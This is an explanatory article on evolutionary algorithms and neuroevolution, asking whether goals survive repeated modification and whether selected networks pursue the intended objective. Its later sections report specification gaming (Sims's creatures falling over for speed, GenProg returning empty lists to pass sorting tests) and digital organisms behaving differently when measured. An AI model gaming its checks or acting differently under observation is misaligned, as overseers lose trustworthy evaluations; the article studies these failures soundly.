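# Evolving Neural Networks: Which Values Survive Repeated Modification

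## What is an evolutionary algorithm, and what would it mean for one to preserve a value?

An evolutionary algorithm is a search method that keeps a population of candidate solutions to a problem, scores them, copies the better ones with changes, and repeats. Researchers have applied such methods to airfoils, circuit layouts, factory schedules and, in neuroevolution, neural networks. A run can last hundreds of generations, and the candidates at the end may share little with those at the start. This does no harm when the only aim is a better score, but it is a problem when someone also wants something to stay the same, such as a goal the network should keep pursuing or an action it should never take. Whether the method preserves such a value depends on where in the system it is encoded.

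Evolutionary algorithms have three main roots. In the 1960s Ingo Rechenberg introduced evolution strategies in Germany to tune the parameters of devices such as airfoils, and Hans-Paul Schwefel developed them further. Lawrence Fogel, Alvin Owens and Michael Walsh developed evolutionary programming, which at first evolved finite-state machines, abstract devices that turn a sequence of input symbols into output symbols. John Holland invented genetic algorithms, also in the 1960s, and developed them with his students at the University of Michigan. According to Mitchell's *An Introduction to Genetic Algorithms*, Holland wanted to study adaptation in nature formally rather than solve a particular engineering problem. The three traditions have since partly merged.

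### One generation, worked by hand

An evolutionary algorithm repeats a loop in which a fitness function scores each candidate and selection picks parents, with higher-scoring candidates more likely to be chosen. Crossover cuts two parents at the same point and swaps their tails, mutation changes a few symbols at random, and replacement determines which candidates form the next generation. In the simple version that Mitchell (1995) describes in *Genetic Algorithms*, the children replace the entire old population, including their parents, and the cycle typically runs for 50 to 500 generations or more. Users specify what they want mainly through the fitness function, which "defines what improvement means" (Eiben and Smith, *What is an Evolutionary Algorithm?*).

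In an example from David Goldberg, who did much to popularise genetic algorithms, four strings of five digits each represent a binary number x, and the fitness of each string is x². *Sample Trace of the Genetic Algorithm*, a handout from the Virginia high school TJHSST, reproduces the example.

| String | x | Fitness (x²) | Share of total fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 01101 | 13 | 169 | 14% |
| 11000 | 24 | 576 | 49% |
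| 01000 | 8 | 64 | 5% |
| 10011 | 19 | 361 | 31% |

Selection works like a roulette wheel on which each string's slot is as wide as its share of the total score. Four spins choose four parents. In Goldberg's version, the wheel lands once on 01101, twice on 11000 and once on 10011. The school's companion handout, TJHSST's *Worksheet on a Simulation of a Genetic Algorithm*, shows the crossover. The strings 01101 and 11000 swap their last digit, producing 01100 and 11001. The second copy of 11000 and the string 10011 swap their last three digits, producing 11011 and 10000. Without mutation, the best score rises from 576 to 729 and the average from about 293 to about 439.

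That is a good generation, but 11000 is gone. Its low-scoring neighbour 01000 disappeared because the wheel never landed on it. The wheel landed on 11000 twice, but crossover broke up both copies while producing a better string.

The spins can also miss the best string, 11000. The chance of this is 51% on any one spin and (594/1170)⁴, or about 6.6%, on all four. Suppose all four miss it, and the parents are 01101 with 10011, and 10011 again with 01000. If the first couple swap tails after the second digit and the other couple after the third, the children are 01011, 10101, 10000 and 01011, with scores of 121, 441, 256 and 121. The best score has dropped from 576 to 441 and the average from 293 to 235. A later crossing could rebuild the lost string's leading pair of 1s, since both digits are still present in the population, but the procedure doesn't guarantee it.

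The usual remedy is elitism, in which the algorithm copies the best string unchanged into the new generation before filling the other places. With the same unlucky spins, 11000 takes the first place and the first three children take the rest. The new population is 11000, 01011, 10101 and 10000, and the best score stays at 576.

Mitchell (1999), in *Selection Methods*, credits the idea to Kenneth De Jong, who published it in 1975, the year of his dissertation, *An Analysis of the Behavior of a Class of Genetic Adaptive Systems*. Mitchell says many researchers have found that it significantly improves performance. *Evolutionary design of photometric systems and its application to Gaia*, on choosing colour filters for a space telescope, also reports a significant gain. Evolution strategies offer a similar choice under another name. Galván and Mooney (2020), in *Neuroevolution in Deep Neural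 Networks*, describe a "comma" form (μ, λ), in which λ offspring replace all μ parents, and a "plus" form (μ + λ), in which parents and offspring compete for the same places. Under the plus form, a good parent keeps its place until enough better candidates appear.

Elitism protects a string only while it has the best score. If elitism is added to Goldberg's lucky generation, 11000 survives one more round, alongside 11011, which scores 729. From then on, 11011 is the elite, and 11000 must again be selected by the roulette wheel to survive. A larger elite or an archive of good candidates delays this loss of protection, but protection still depends on score.

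The rule also relies on a repeatable score. If a candidate's score can vary between trials, the elite may be a mediocre candidate that scored well by luck. Mitchell describes keeping the top candidates and testing them again each generation, so that the estimates of their fitness slowly become more reliable. Candidates that ranked highly by luck then tend to lose their place.

### The network and its encoding

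A neural network is a mathematical function made of simple units and the connections between them. Each connection has a numerical weight. A unit multiplies each incoming signal by its connection's weight, adds up the results, applies a fixed function to the sum and sends the outcome to other units. The network takes in data such as sensor readings or the pixels of an image and outputs a decision. With the wiring fixed, the weights determine what the network does. Backpropagation, the usual way to set them, calculates what small change to each weight would reduce the error. *The Basics*, a chapter of the textbook *Neuroevolution* (Risi, Tang and colleagues, 2025), explains that evolution needs only a way to judge how good a candidate is, without this calculation, which makes it attractive when a reward arrives long after the actions that earned it.

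The algorithm usually works on an inherited description of the network, called the encoding or genotype. A decoder builds the working network from this description, and the network and its behaviour together make up the phenotype. In a small example from Eiben and Smith, the number 18 is the phenotype and the binary string 10010 is its genotype. A network's encoding may be a list of weights, a wiring diagram, or a rule for growing the wiring.

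Eiben and Smith point out that a given genotype yields one phenotype and one fitness value, whereas several genotypes can yield the same phenotype, and quite different phenotypes can earn the same score. (This assumes a repeatable score and a network that does not go on learning in use.) An unchanged encoding therefore means an unchanged network, but an unchanged score is very weak evidence of one, since a completely different network may have earned it.

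Parts of an encoding can have no effect. Galván and Mooney show an example from a system that evolves image classifiers, where a gene in the genotype has no counterpart in the finished network. Other parts can have large effects. Bäck, Hammel and Schwefel (1997), in *Evolutionary Computation*, warn that a complicated decoding step can add nonlinearities of its own to a problem. With such a decoder, changing one digit of the string may change the behaviour a great deal.

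### Where a value can sit

Suppose a team that wants clean rooms evolves a neural network to control a cleaning robot. Each candidate network drives the robot around some test rooms for ten minutes, and its fitness is the amount of dirt the robot picks up, measured in grams by a meter in the intake. After 500 generations, somebody asks whether the robot has kept its original value, cleanliness. That question could mean at least four things.

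A claim that a value was preserved may be about the fitness function. The rule "count the dirt collected" is in the program that runs the evolution, where mutation never changes it. It is the same in generation 500 as in generation 1 unless the team has edited it. Even so, a fixed rule can reward different behaviour as circumstances change. If several robots share a room, the amount each one collects depends on how the others drive. Mitchell notes that a living organism's fitness likewise depends on the other organisms around it, so the fitness of a genotype changes as the population does.

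Preserving a value may instead mean preserving a passage of the encoding. Suppose the team wrote a block of twenty digits into the first generation's genotype, and the decoder reads them as an instruction to wire the dirt sensor to the wheels so that the robot turns towards dirt. The passage survives if the descendants carry the same twenty digits, which crossover and mutation can change like any others. Even if the digits stay intact, they may stop affecting the robot's behaviour, for instance if a change elsewhere in the genotype cuts the sensor off. Many encodings contain no such passage. In a plain list of weights, any tendency to head for dirt comes from many numbers together, and none of them means "dirt".

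The held objective is what the evolved network itself pursues or is disposed to do. Suppose the dust in the test rooms always gathers along the walls. One network steers by its dirt sensor, while another ignores the sensor and follows walls. Both collect 40 grams, so selection on grams cannot separate them. If sand is put in the middle of the floor, the sensor-guided robot cleans it up while the wall-follower circles the edge. Calling wall-following an objective is perhaps generous, but it is a real disposition that a test can reveal. Value drift is an unchosen change in the held objective over successive modifications. It can happen here without changing the score, if wall-followers happen to leave more copies than sensor-users for a few generations.

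Finally, the question may be about the intended value, which is what the team wanted. Here that means clean rooms, and presumably an unbroken vase and an unhurt cat. These aims affect the loop only to the extent that someone builds them into the score, the encoding or the test rooms. A robot that tips out its bin and sweeps up the same dirt again would score well on the meter without leaving the room any cleaner. In the textbook's *Introduction*, Risi and colleagues say one attraction of neuroevolution is that it can serve several goals at once, "some of which may be ill-defined". That may well be so, but selection still needs a ranking of the candidates, and whoever supplies the ranking has made the ill-defined goal definite, possibly in the wrong way.

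Keeping a value in one of these places can mean giving it up in another. A team that discovers the bin-tipping trick will rewrite the fitness function to stay faithful to the intended value. If the team protected the old fitness function against all changes, it would preserve the mistake.

### How strong a guarantee

Claims that a value "survives" also differ in strength. Some are certain because they follow from the design of the procedure, however the random draws fall. For example, under elitism, with a repeatable score and a fixed fitness function, the best score in the population can never go down from one generation to the next. But it may not improve either. Eiben and Smith note that evolutionary algorithms mostly come with no guarantee of reaching an optimum, and the theorems that prove eventual success need further conditions.

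Other claims are probable, with a stated bound on the chance of failure. One example is the 6.6% risk that four spins all miss 11000. Another is the risk that mutation alters the robot's twenty-digit passage. At a mutation rate of 0.001 per digit, which Mitchell gives as an example of the very small rates in common use, that risk is at most 20 × 0.001, or 2%, each time the passage is copied. This figure leaves out crossover, and a bound for a whole lineage has to account for every copying in it.

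In 1987, James Baker proposed replacing the repeated spins of the wheel with a single spin and several evenly spaced pointers, one for each parent needed. Mitchell explains that this keeps the number of times a string is a parent close to its expected number, which is its fitness divided by the average. For 11000 that is 576/292.5, or about 1.97, so under Baker's method the string becomes a parent at least once and at most twice. This removes the 6.6% risk that it is never chosen. Crossover can still change the string afterwards, and only something like elitism guarantees that an unchanged copy survives.

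The weakest claims rest on tests. The team tries the finished robot in 300 rooms, and it heads for the dirt in every one. If those rooms are a random sample of the rooms where the robot will work, the team can say with 95% confidence that it fails in fewer than about 1% of them. That bound doesn't cover kinds of rooms the team never sampled, or the robot's descendants ten generations later, which are different networks.

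The team can easily get the strongest guarantee for the fitness function by leaving its file unchanged. It is much less clear how strong a guarantee anyone can get for a passage of the encoding that must survive thousands of copies, or for a held objective that isn't explicitly written in any line of the encoding. The intended value is even harder to guarantee because the team has never fully written it down.

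## How are neural networks evolved?

Researchers have evolved the weights of neural networks, their wiring, rules that generate the wiring, and the programs that build and train them. The choice determines what a child network can inherit as an exact copy, because an encoding can pass on only what it contains. Everything else about the child comes from the decoder, new training or chance.

### NEAT: evolving wiring and weights together

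The simplest method fixes the wiring in advance, writes the weights in a list and treats the list like one of Goldberg's strings. Crossover then does damage that his example doesn't show. Most networks have hidden units, which lie between the inputs and the outputs, and their order in the list doesn't affect what the network does. A network with hidden units A, B and C behaves the same as one with those units in the order C, B, A. If these two swap tails after the first unit, the children are A, B, A and C, B, C, and each is missing one of the three units that both parents had. Ten hidden units can be listed in more than 3.6 million orders. Researchers call this the competing conventions problem, and it gets worse when the parents also differ in their wiring.

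In *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies*, Stanley and Miikkulainen (2002) present NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), a method that records where each gene came from. *Data-efficient Neuroevolution with Kernel-Based Surrogate Models* (2018) describes NEAT as the standard method of neuroevolution, with uses from video games to particle physics.

A NEAT genome is mainly a list of connection genes. Each gene specifies a connection's start and end units, its weight, whether it is on, and an innovation number. When a mutation creates a connection, the new gene gets the next number from a counter that the whole population shares, and descendants inherit that number unchanged. If the same mutation happens twice in one generation, both genes get the same number. Two genes with the same number therefore describe the same connection, although their weights may differ.

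Two kinds of mutation change the wiring. One adds a connection with a random weight between two unconnected units. The other switches off an existing connection and puts a new unit in its place, with one connection leading in and another leading out. The incoming connection has a weight of 1 and the outgoing one takes the old weight, so the network behaves almost as it did before.

In the example below, units 1 and 2 are sensors, 3 is the output and 4 is a hidden unit. A shared ancestor acquired unit 4 when a mutation split the connection from 2 to 3, which is why gene 2 is off in both parents. Parent A later gained a connection from 1 to 4, and parent B gained one from the output back to 4.

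| Innovation number | Connection | Parent A (higher score) | Parent B | Child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 → 3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 2 → 3 | −0.5, off | −0.9, off | −0.5, off |
| 3 | 2 → 4 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 4 → 3 | −0.5 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 5 | 1 → 4 | 0.6 | none | 0.6 |
| 6 | 3 → 4 | none | 0.8 | none |

The algorithm lines the genes up by number. When both parents have a gene, the child gets one parent's version at random. When only one parent has a gene, the child inherits it only if that parent has the higher score, so the child gets gene 5 and not gene 6. In Stanley and Miikkulainen's settings, a gene that is off in either parent has a 75% chance of being off in the child. Gene 2 is off in both parents, so it has a 25% chance of turning back on in the child.

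The child in the table has exactly the same wiring as parent A, but its weights are a mixture. The connection from unit 4 to the output has a weight of −0.1, compared with −0.5 in parent A, so the same signal from that unit has a fifth of the effect on the output.

A new connection or unit usually lowers the score at first, because its weights have had no time to adjust. In open competition it would probably disappear before it became useful. NEAT therefore divides the population into species, using a distance δ between two genomes:

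δ = c₁E/N + c₂D/N + c₃W̄

E is the count of excess genes, which are numbered higher than any gene in the other genome. D is the count of disjoint genes, which have no match but are numbered within the other genome's range. W̄ is the average difference between the weights of matching genes. N is the number of genes in the larger genome, though it can be set to 1 if both have fewer than 20. The constants c₁, c₂ and c₃ set how much each term counts, and Stanley and Miikkulainen mostly used 1, 1 and 0.4. The two parents in the table have one excess gene, one disjoint gene and an average weight difference of 0.35, so with N at 1 their distance is 1 + 1 + 0.14, or 2.14. This is under the usual threshold of 3.0, so they can belong to the same species. One more unmatched gene would have put them over the threshold, and genomes from different species were very rarely crossed.

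NEAT then divides each network's score by the number of networks in its species, which stops any one species from taking over. It also copies the best network of every species with more than five members into the next generation unchanged. This protects a wider range of networks than elitism across the whole population does, since a network only needs to be the best in its species. But if a species' best score hasn't improved for 15 generations, NEAT doesn't let that species reproduce.

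Without that protection, a network's weights hardly ever survive intact. Stanley and Miikkulainen mutated the weights of 80% of genomes, and in those genomes every weight changed, usually by a small random amount and one time in ten to a new value. A weight therefore has at best a 20% chance of staying the same through one copying, and about a one in ten million chance through ten. The connection's number and the two nodes it joins never change as long as the gene exists. If the cleaning robot had a NEAT network, every descendant might still have the connection from the dirt sensor to the wheels, but its weight might turn some of them towards dirt and others away from it.

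NEAT starts from networks with no hidden units and adds structure only by mutation, so the early networks are tiny. It solved exclusive-or, a small logic problem that requires at least one hidden unit, in all 100 runs, taking 32 generations on average. Engineers still use it for small controllers. For example, *NEAT and HyperNEAT based Design for Soft Actuator Controllers* (2025) applies it to actuators for soft robots.

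### Rules that generate the wiring

NEAT has a gene for every connection, which makes it a direct encoding. A network with a million connections would need a million genes, and evolution would have to find a good value for each one separately. In an indirect encoding, the genome contains a rule, and a decoder computes the connections from it.

Kenneth Stanley's compositional pattern-producing networks (CPPNs) are rules of this type. A CPPN is a small network whose units apply functions such as waves and bell curves, and it turns a position in space into a value. Stanley modelled it on the chemical gradients that pattern an embryo, but it produces the pattern without simulating growth. HyperNEAT, which he published with David D'Ambrosio and Jason Gauci in 2009, uses a CPPN to wire a much larger network. The designers give each unit of the large network a position in space. For each pair of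 units, the decoder feeds both positions into the CPPN and uses the output as the connection's weight, leaving out connections with weights close to zero. NEAT evolves only the CPPN.

Suppose five sensors sit in a row opposite five motors, and the rule sets the weights with a bell curve, so the weight is largest between a sensor and the motor straight across from it and falls off with sideways distance. Two numbers, the curve's height and its width, determine all 25 weights. If a mutation changes the height from 1 to −1, all 25 weights change sign, and a robot that steered towards things now steers away from them. The same two numbers could also determine the 10,000 weights between a hundred sensors and a hundred motors.

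A child that inherits the rule and the map unchanged gets an identical network. There are far fewer places for a mutation to occur than in a direct encoding, but a single mutation can alter the whole network. Stanley and Miikkulainen had avoided indirect encodings in NEAT because these can "bias the search in unpredictable ways". Indirect encodings do well on tasks with regular structure. *Deep Neuroevolution* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017) cites experiments on walking robots in which HyperNEAT's encoding greatly improved performance and needed less data.

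### Evolving the architecture and training the weights anew

Backpropagation is good at setting weights, so many researchers use it for that and evolve only the architecture, meaning how the parts are connected and which operation each one performs. The best-known example is *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2018).

Their genome describes two small modules, called cells, which the decoder stacks many times to make an image classifier. Each cell has five steps. A step takes two earlier results, applies an operation to each, such as a filter that slides across the image, and adds the outcomes. A mutation changes nothing in 5% of cases. Otherwise, it reconnects one input to a different earlier result or swaps one operation for another from a fixed list.

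The procedure starts by training and testing 100 random architectures. It then draws 25 models at random, makes a mutated copy of the most accurate one's architecture, trains the copy, adds it to the population, and removes a model to make room. Standard tournament selection removes the worst model in the sample, whereas regularized evolution removes the oldest model in the population, however accurate it is.

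Real and colleagues conjectured that removing models by age helps because it stops the search from relying on lucky training runs. If the search removes only bad models, one that was merely lucky in training may stay for the whole experiment and have many children. If it removes every model after a set time, an architecture can stay in the population only by passing to a child, which has to train from scratch and do well again. This explanation fitted their small-scale comparisons and an artificial problem whose only difficulty was noise in the scores.

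Even the best model stays in the population for only 100 cycles. In each cycle, 25 draws from 100 models give it a 22% chance of being sampled, so a model that wins whenever it is drawn has about 22 children. Only one in twenty children comes from the mutation that changes nothing, so the best architecture leaves an average of about one exact copy that way. The population therefore mostly preserves similarities between related architectures rather than exact designs. However, the search keeps a separate record of every model it has trained and returns the most accurate one at the end.

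Each experiment trained 20,000 models on 450 graphics processors over about seven days. In 2018, the best design, AmoebaNet-A, reached a record 83.9% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 categories. Reinforcement learning, in which a second network proposed the architectures and learned from their scores, reached a final accuracy similar to evolution's, but evolution improved faster early on.

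Real and colleagues ran their search entirely on CIFAR-10, a collection of much smaller pictures than ImageNet's. They then enlarged the evolved architecture and trained it on ImageNet from scratch, without keeping the trained weights. Each child in the search also starts without its parent's trained weights. Training one architecture twice from different random starting weights produces different networks. If a disposition depends on the weights, a child has it only if its own training produces it again, which depends on the training data and procedure as much as on the genome. Some systems do pass trained weights to the child to save time, so the child also inherits whatever the parent had learned.

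### Evolving the weights of large networks

Felipe Petroski Such and colleagues at Uber AI Labs used a very simple genetic algorithm to evolve networks with more than four million weights, which many researchers had assumed was too many for evolution to set. The networks played Atari games from the pixels on the screen. In each generation, the 20 best networks became the parents of the next thousand. Each child was a copy of one parent with a small random number added to every weight, without crossover. One elite network also passed on unchanged. To avoid choosing a network that had just been lucky, the researchers had each of the top ten candidates play 30 more games before choosing the elite.

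Storing and sending a thousand such networks would be slow, so they wrote the genome in a different form. A computer's random numbers come from a generator that always gives the same sequence for the same starting number, or seed. One seed is therefore enough to reproduce a whole mutation, with all its millions of random numbers. If θₙ stands for the weights after n generations, τₙ for the seed of the nth mutation, ε(τₙ) for the random numbers it generates and σ for the size of the mutation, then

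θₙ = θₙ₋₁ + σε(τₙ)

and a first seed, τ₀, generates the starting weights. The genome is the list of seeds. A network with 500 generations of ancestors needs 501 seeds of 28 bits, or about 1,750 bytes, whereas four million weights at four bytes each take up 16 million. The saving has a price in computation, because the decoder has to repeat every mutation to rebuild the network.

In this encoding, a child's list of seeds is its parent's list with one more seed at the end, so every earlier entry remains. But each mutation changes every weight in the network. On Atari, the mutations had a standard deviation of 0.002, so 500 independent ones would typically shift each weight by about 0.045, ignoring the effect of selection. That is as large as the typical starting weight of a unit with 500 inputs. The inherited list can therefore survive intact while the network it describes becomes a different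 one. Rebuilding the network from the list also requires the same random number generator, starting procedure and wiring. Changing one digit of a seed would replace an entire mutation, not just one weight.

Across 13 games, the method did about as well as the leading learning algorithms of 2017, though which one did best varied by game. It took about four hours on one desktop computer. But it took about 15 times as long as another evolutionary method to teach a simulated humanoid to walk, and did slightly worse.

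That rival was the version of evolution strategies in Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*. It has descended a long way from Rechenberg's. There is one current network, with weights θₜ. The algorithm makes n temporary copies and adds different random noise εᵢ, scaled by σ, to the weights of each. It scores every copy and then moves the current network towards the noise that went with high scores:

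θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + α · (1/nσ) · Σ Fᵢεᵢ

Fᵢ is the score of copy i, the sum runs over all n copies, and the learning rate α sets the size of the step. For example, if a network has a single weight of 1.0, σ is 0.1, and two copies get noise of +1 and −1, the copies have weights of 1.1 and 0.9. If they score 12 and 10, the sum is 12 − 10 = 2. Dividing by nσ, which is 0.2, gives 10, so with α at 0.01 the weight rises by 0.1 to 1.1.

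Each new set of weights combines the results from all the scored copies, so no single copy becomes a parent, and the old network is replaced too. The wiring stays the same. In a network with many weights, one that has no influence on the score still shifts a little at each step, because its random changes will happen to coincide with good or bad scores. Salimans and colleagues also shrank all the weights slightly during training, to keep them from growing too large for the random changes to matter. This shrinking would tend to weaken a trait that the score doesn't reward.

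The formula raises the average score of the noisy copies, so it favours networks that still work after small random changes. Such and colleagues found a drawback of this in a maze. In eight out of ten runs, evolution strategies got stuck near a narrow corridor that their genetic algorithm passed without trouble. They think too many of the noisy copies crashed into the walls, which lowered the average even when the best copies got through.

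Evolution strategies are easy to run in parallel on many machines. If each machine has the others' random seeds, it can regenerate their noise, so the machines need to exchange only scores. Salimans and colleagues trained the walking humanoid in under ten minutes using 1,440 parallel workers. Researchers have since used the same approach to fine-tune language models.

### Language models as the source of mutations

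A random change to a computer program usually breaks it, but a large language model, a neural network trained on vast amounts of text and code, can propose changes that make sense. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses such models in place of random mutation (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025). The user supplies a program that runs, however poorly, and an evaluation function that scores it. Comments in the program mark the code that may change. AlphaEvolve picks a parent from a database of earlier programs and puts it into a prompt, together with other good programs and their scores. A language model returns edits, each giving an exact passage from the parent and its replacement. The system applies the edits, runs the new program, scores it and stores promising results in the database.

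In one illustration, the program trains an image classifier. The model's edit increases the number of blocks in the network from three to six and changes the training method. The child inherits none of the weights the parent learned and has to learn its own. In many other uses, the candidates are algorithms or mathematical constructions, not neural networks.

Edits can only change code inside the marked blocks, so everything outside them, including the evaluation function, is passed down unchanged. Lines inside the blocks that the edits don't touch also stay the same. The user can instead let the model rewrite a whole block, which is useful for short programs, but then a line survives only if the model writes it again. The mutations also depend on the language model and the instructions in its prompt. Neither is part of the genome, and changing either would lead to different mutations of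 the same parent. AlphaEvolve can evolve the instructions too.

AlphaEvolve's results were strong by the standards of May 2025. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs. On more than 50 open mathematics problems, it matched the best known construction about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time. It also improved the scheduling of Google's data centres and sped up training of the language model it runs on. It needed thousands of language model samples, while its predecessor, FunSearch, used millions.

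Others soon adopted the method. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) applies AlphaEvolve to more mathematical problems and lists open-source successors such as OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. Another successor, *CodeEvolve* (2025), equalled or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. Google Cloud's user guide, *Overview of AlphaEvolve*, calls for code that already works correctly and only needs to perform better.

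*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) uses AlphaEvolve to speed up computation on encrypted data. The paper explains that only correct, high-scoring programs go back into the database. To keep some variety, AlphaEvolve may divide the database into separate populations, or sort programs by features such as length and keep the best of each type. As with NEAT's species, a program can then survive without having the best score overall.

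The evaluation function can be hard to write. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that experts spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that would guide it to valid solutions. They had to learn what their problem required, partly by looking at the results AlphaEvolve returned.

*ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026) applied this kind of search to the design of language models. In each round, a language model reads some earlier programs and notes from the research literature, then writes a new program. The system runs it, and an analyzer turns the logs into a short report for later rounds. A new program can therefore use lessons, written in plain language, from an earlier program whose code it doesn't share.

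In their largest experiment, Xu and colleagues looked for better versions of attention, the part of a language model that relates each word to earlier ones. The system started from DeltaNet, a fast design by human researchers, and produced 1,350 candidates over 1,773 rounds. It trained each candidate as a small model of about 20 million weights, then trained the promising designs again at 340 million. At 340 million weights, 105 designs beat DeltaNet. The researchers then trained five of these from scratch with 1.3 billion weights.

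The best of the five averaged 52.01% over 16 benchmarks, compared with 51.04% for DeltaNet and 51.38% for Mamba2, a stronger human design. The gains were small and uneven. One of the five did slightly worse than DeltaNet on the ten benchmarks that had guided the search, and another did slightly worse than DeltaNet on the other six.

The search maintained some requirements by checking each new design for them instead of relying on inheritance. For example, a language model must not look ahead at the words it is supposed to predict, and a careless change to the attention code can let it do so. ASI-Evolve had an agent check every new design for this error before training, and later tests checked the promising designs again. Any generation can produce a design that breaks the rule, and the check removes it. This depends on the check being reliable, and an agent reading code can make mistakes.

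The fitness function was less fixed than AlphaEvolve's usual formula. Part of each score came from benchmark results and part from a language model's rating of the design's complexity, efficiency and originality. Replacing that model with a newer one would therefore change the fitness function, even if the formula stayed the same.

Xu and colleagues also evolved instructions for cleaning training data, which raised the average score of a model with 3 billion weights from 40.17 to 44.13 over 18 benchmarks. In a third experiment, they evolved the algorithm for reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a language model for good answers. After 300 rounds, ten candidates beat the standard method on a small model, and three of them also gave statistically significant improvements on a larger one. The best candidate raised the score on one set of competition problems from 67.5%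 to 80%. Evolved data and training algorithms can affect everything a model learns to do, including dispositions that nobody is testing. The fitness function for the reinforcement learning algorithm counted only accuracy on mathematics benchmarks and a language model's rating of the algorithm, so it did not measure how else the trained models behaved.

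## Does a network selected for an objective come to pursue that objective?

A network selected for an objective does not reliably come to pursue it, even if the fitness function never changes. A wall-following robot can score as well as one that steers by its dirt sensor, and selection can't distinguish between networks that score equally in every test, even if they would behave differently elsewhere.

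### Four rules with the same score

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 accounts of evolutionary experiments that surprised the researchers who ran them. In one, Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune evolved networks that learn during their lives. Each network met a series of objects and was rewarded for eating edible ones and punished for eating poisonous ones. Which objects were edible changed at random every generation, so that the networks would have to learn it afresh. The best networks had almost no connections and used little of their sensor input. The researchers had always alternated food and poison, so a network could score perfectly by treating each object as the opposite of the last and eating every other one.

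A simplified version shows how complete such a tie can be. Suppose a network has two inputs, which indicate whether the current item is food and whether the network ate the previous item. It gains a point for each piece of food it eats and loses a point for each piece of poison it eats. The test has ten items that alternate between food and poison, starting with food. A network with a perfect score encounters only two of the four possible input combinations: food after not eating, which it must eat, and poison after eating, which it must refuse. Its responses to food after eating and poison after not eating don't affect its score, so four different rules earn the maximum of 5 points.

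| Rule | Food after eating | Poison after not eating | Score, alternating | Score, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat all food and no poison | eat | refuse | 5 | 5 |
| Eat every other item | refuse | eat | 5 | 1 |
| Eat everything except poison that follows a meal | eat | eat | 5 | 3 |
| Eat food, but never two items in a row | refuse | refuse | 5 | 3 |

The last column uses the order food, food, poison, poison, food, poison, poison, food, food, poison. The rules produce different results only with this order. AI researchers call this kind of failure goal misgeneralization, in which a system stays competent in new conditions but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

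The number of tied rules grows very quickly with the number of untested cases. Ten yes-or-no inputs can combine in 1,024 ways. If the tests cover 1,000 of these, more than 16 million rules (2²⁴) can get the same score and differ only on the remaining 24. Which of them evolves depends on the encoding, the mutations and chance, because the fitness function can't distinguish between them. In Ellefsen's experiment, alternation needed hardly any wiring, which probably made it easier to evolve than real learning.

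Once the researchers had found the problem, they solved it by shuffling the items. But a new condition affects selection only if it turns up often enough in the tests. Suppose only one test in 200 uses a random order. The "every other item" rule averages zero points in those tests, so its overall average falls from 5 to 4.975, a disadvantage of 0.5%. *Fruit of Preterition* gives a rule of thumb that selection outweighs chance only if the difference in fitness multiplied by the effective population size is at least 1. A disadvantage of 0.5% meets that threshold in an effective population of about 200. In a smaller one, whether the rule survives depends mostly on neutral drift.

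### When the score misses the purpose

The food-and-poison score was reasonable, but the tests were flawed. In other cases the score itself is wrong. *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (2019), which discusses a cleaning robot with an evolved controller, treats a wrong score as one of the main ways an evolved system can cause accidents.

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of blocks, along with the small neural networks that moved their joints. He wanted them to walk or crawl, and scored each creature by its average speed during ten simulated seconds. The population became tall and rigid. The creatures fell over, which gave them a high speed for a short time, and some added a somersault to get further. To prevent this, Sims had to let each creature settle before he started measuring.

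These creatures were disposed to fall over. In a trial of a minute instead of ten seconds, a creature that could only fall would spend most of the time on the ground. The creatures satisfied the fitness function, but it would be a stretch to say that they pursued speed, and they had not acquired the objective Sims had in mind either.

Correcting the score may only change how creatures exploit it. Peter Krcah, working in a different simulator, bred creatures to jump and scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some evolved into tall towers that didn't move. He then scored the greatest height reached by the block that had started closest to the ground. Some runs produced creatures with a heavy head on a long thin pole, which kicked off, fell head first and swung the foot of the pole into the air. Their scores were nearly ten times better, and Krcah learned what was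 happening only by watching them.

Evolved programs have similar faults. GenProg repairs faulty software by evolving changes to it, and its fitness function counts the tests the program passes. When MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a sorting program, the tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list has nothing out of order. In an experiment on digital organisms, the population came to behave differently when it was being measured, so the measurements no longer predicted its ordinary behaviour.

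Lehman and colleagues think the most common surprise in the field is probably a gap between what researchers meant to select and what they did select. Their collection can't show how common it is, since they chose the best stories from 90 submissions. In most of the stories, researchers fixed the problem, but they did so after somebody had looked at the behaviour. An automated run that reports only scores would have listed the unintended solutions as its best.

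### Experiments with inherited goals

Researchers have to guess a falling creature's objective from what it does. Some have instead put an explicit goal in the genome, so they can compare it directly with fitness.

In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (1992), David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated creatures that evolve and also learn during their lives. Mitchell and Forrest describe the design in *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life* (1993). The creatures move around a grid that contains food, predators and hiding places, and each has two neural networks. The evaluation network rates how good the current situation is. Its weights come from the genome and stay fixed for life, so it acts as an inborn set of goals. The action network chooses the moves. Its starting weights are also inherited, but they change with experience. After every move, the creature compares the new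 rating with the previous one and uses the difference to adjust the action network. No fitness function scores the creatures. Those that eat enough and avoid predators have the energy to reproduce, and their offspring inherit the evaluation weights and the starting action weights, with mutations.

In Ackley and Littman's experiments, populations that could both evolve and learn survived longest, those that could only learn survived almost as long, and those that could only evolve died out far sooner. The researchers also tracked the genes involved in approaching food. Early in a run, the genes that made the evaluation network rate nearby food as good hardly varied across the population, while the genes for the starting behaviour varied more. Later the pattern reversed, as the behaviour genes became more uniform and the evaluation genes more varied.

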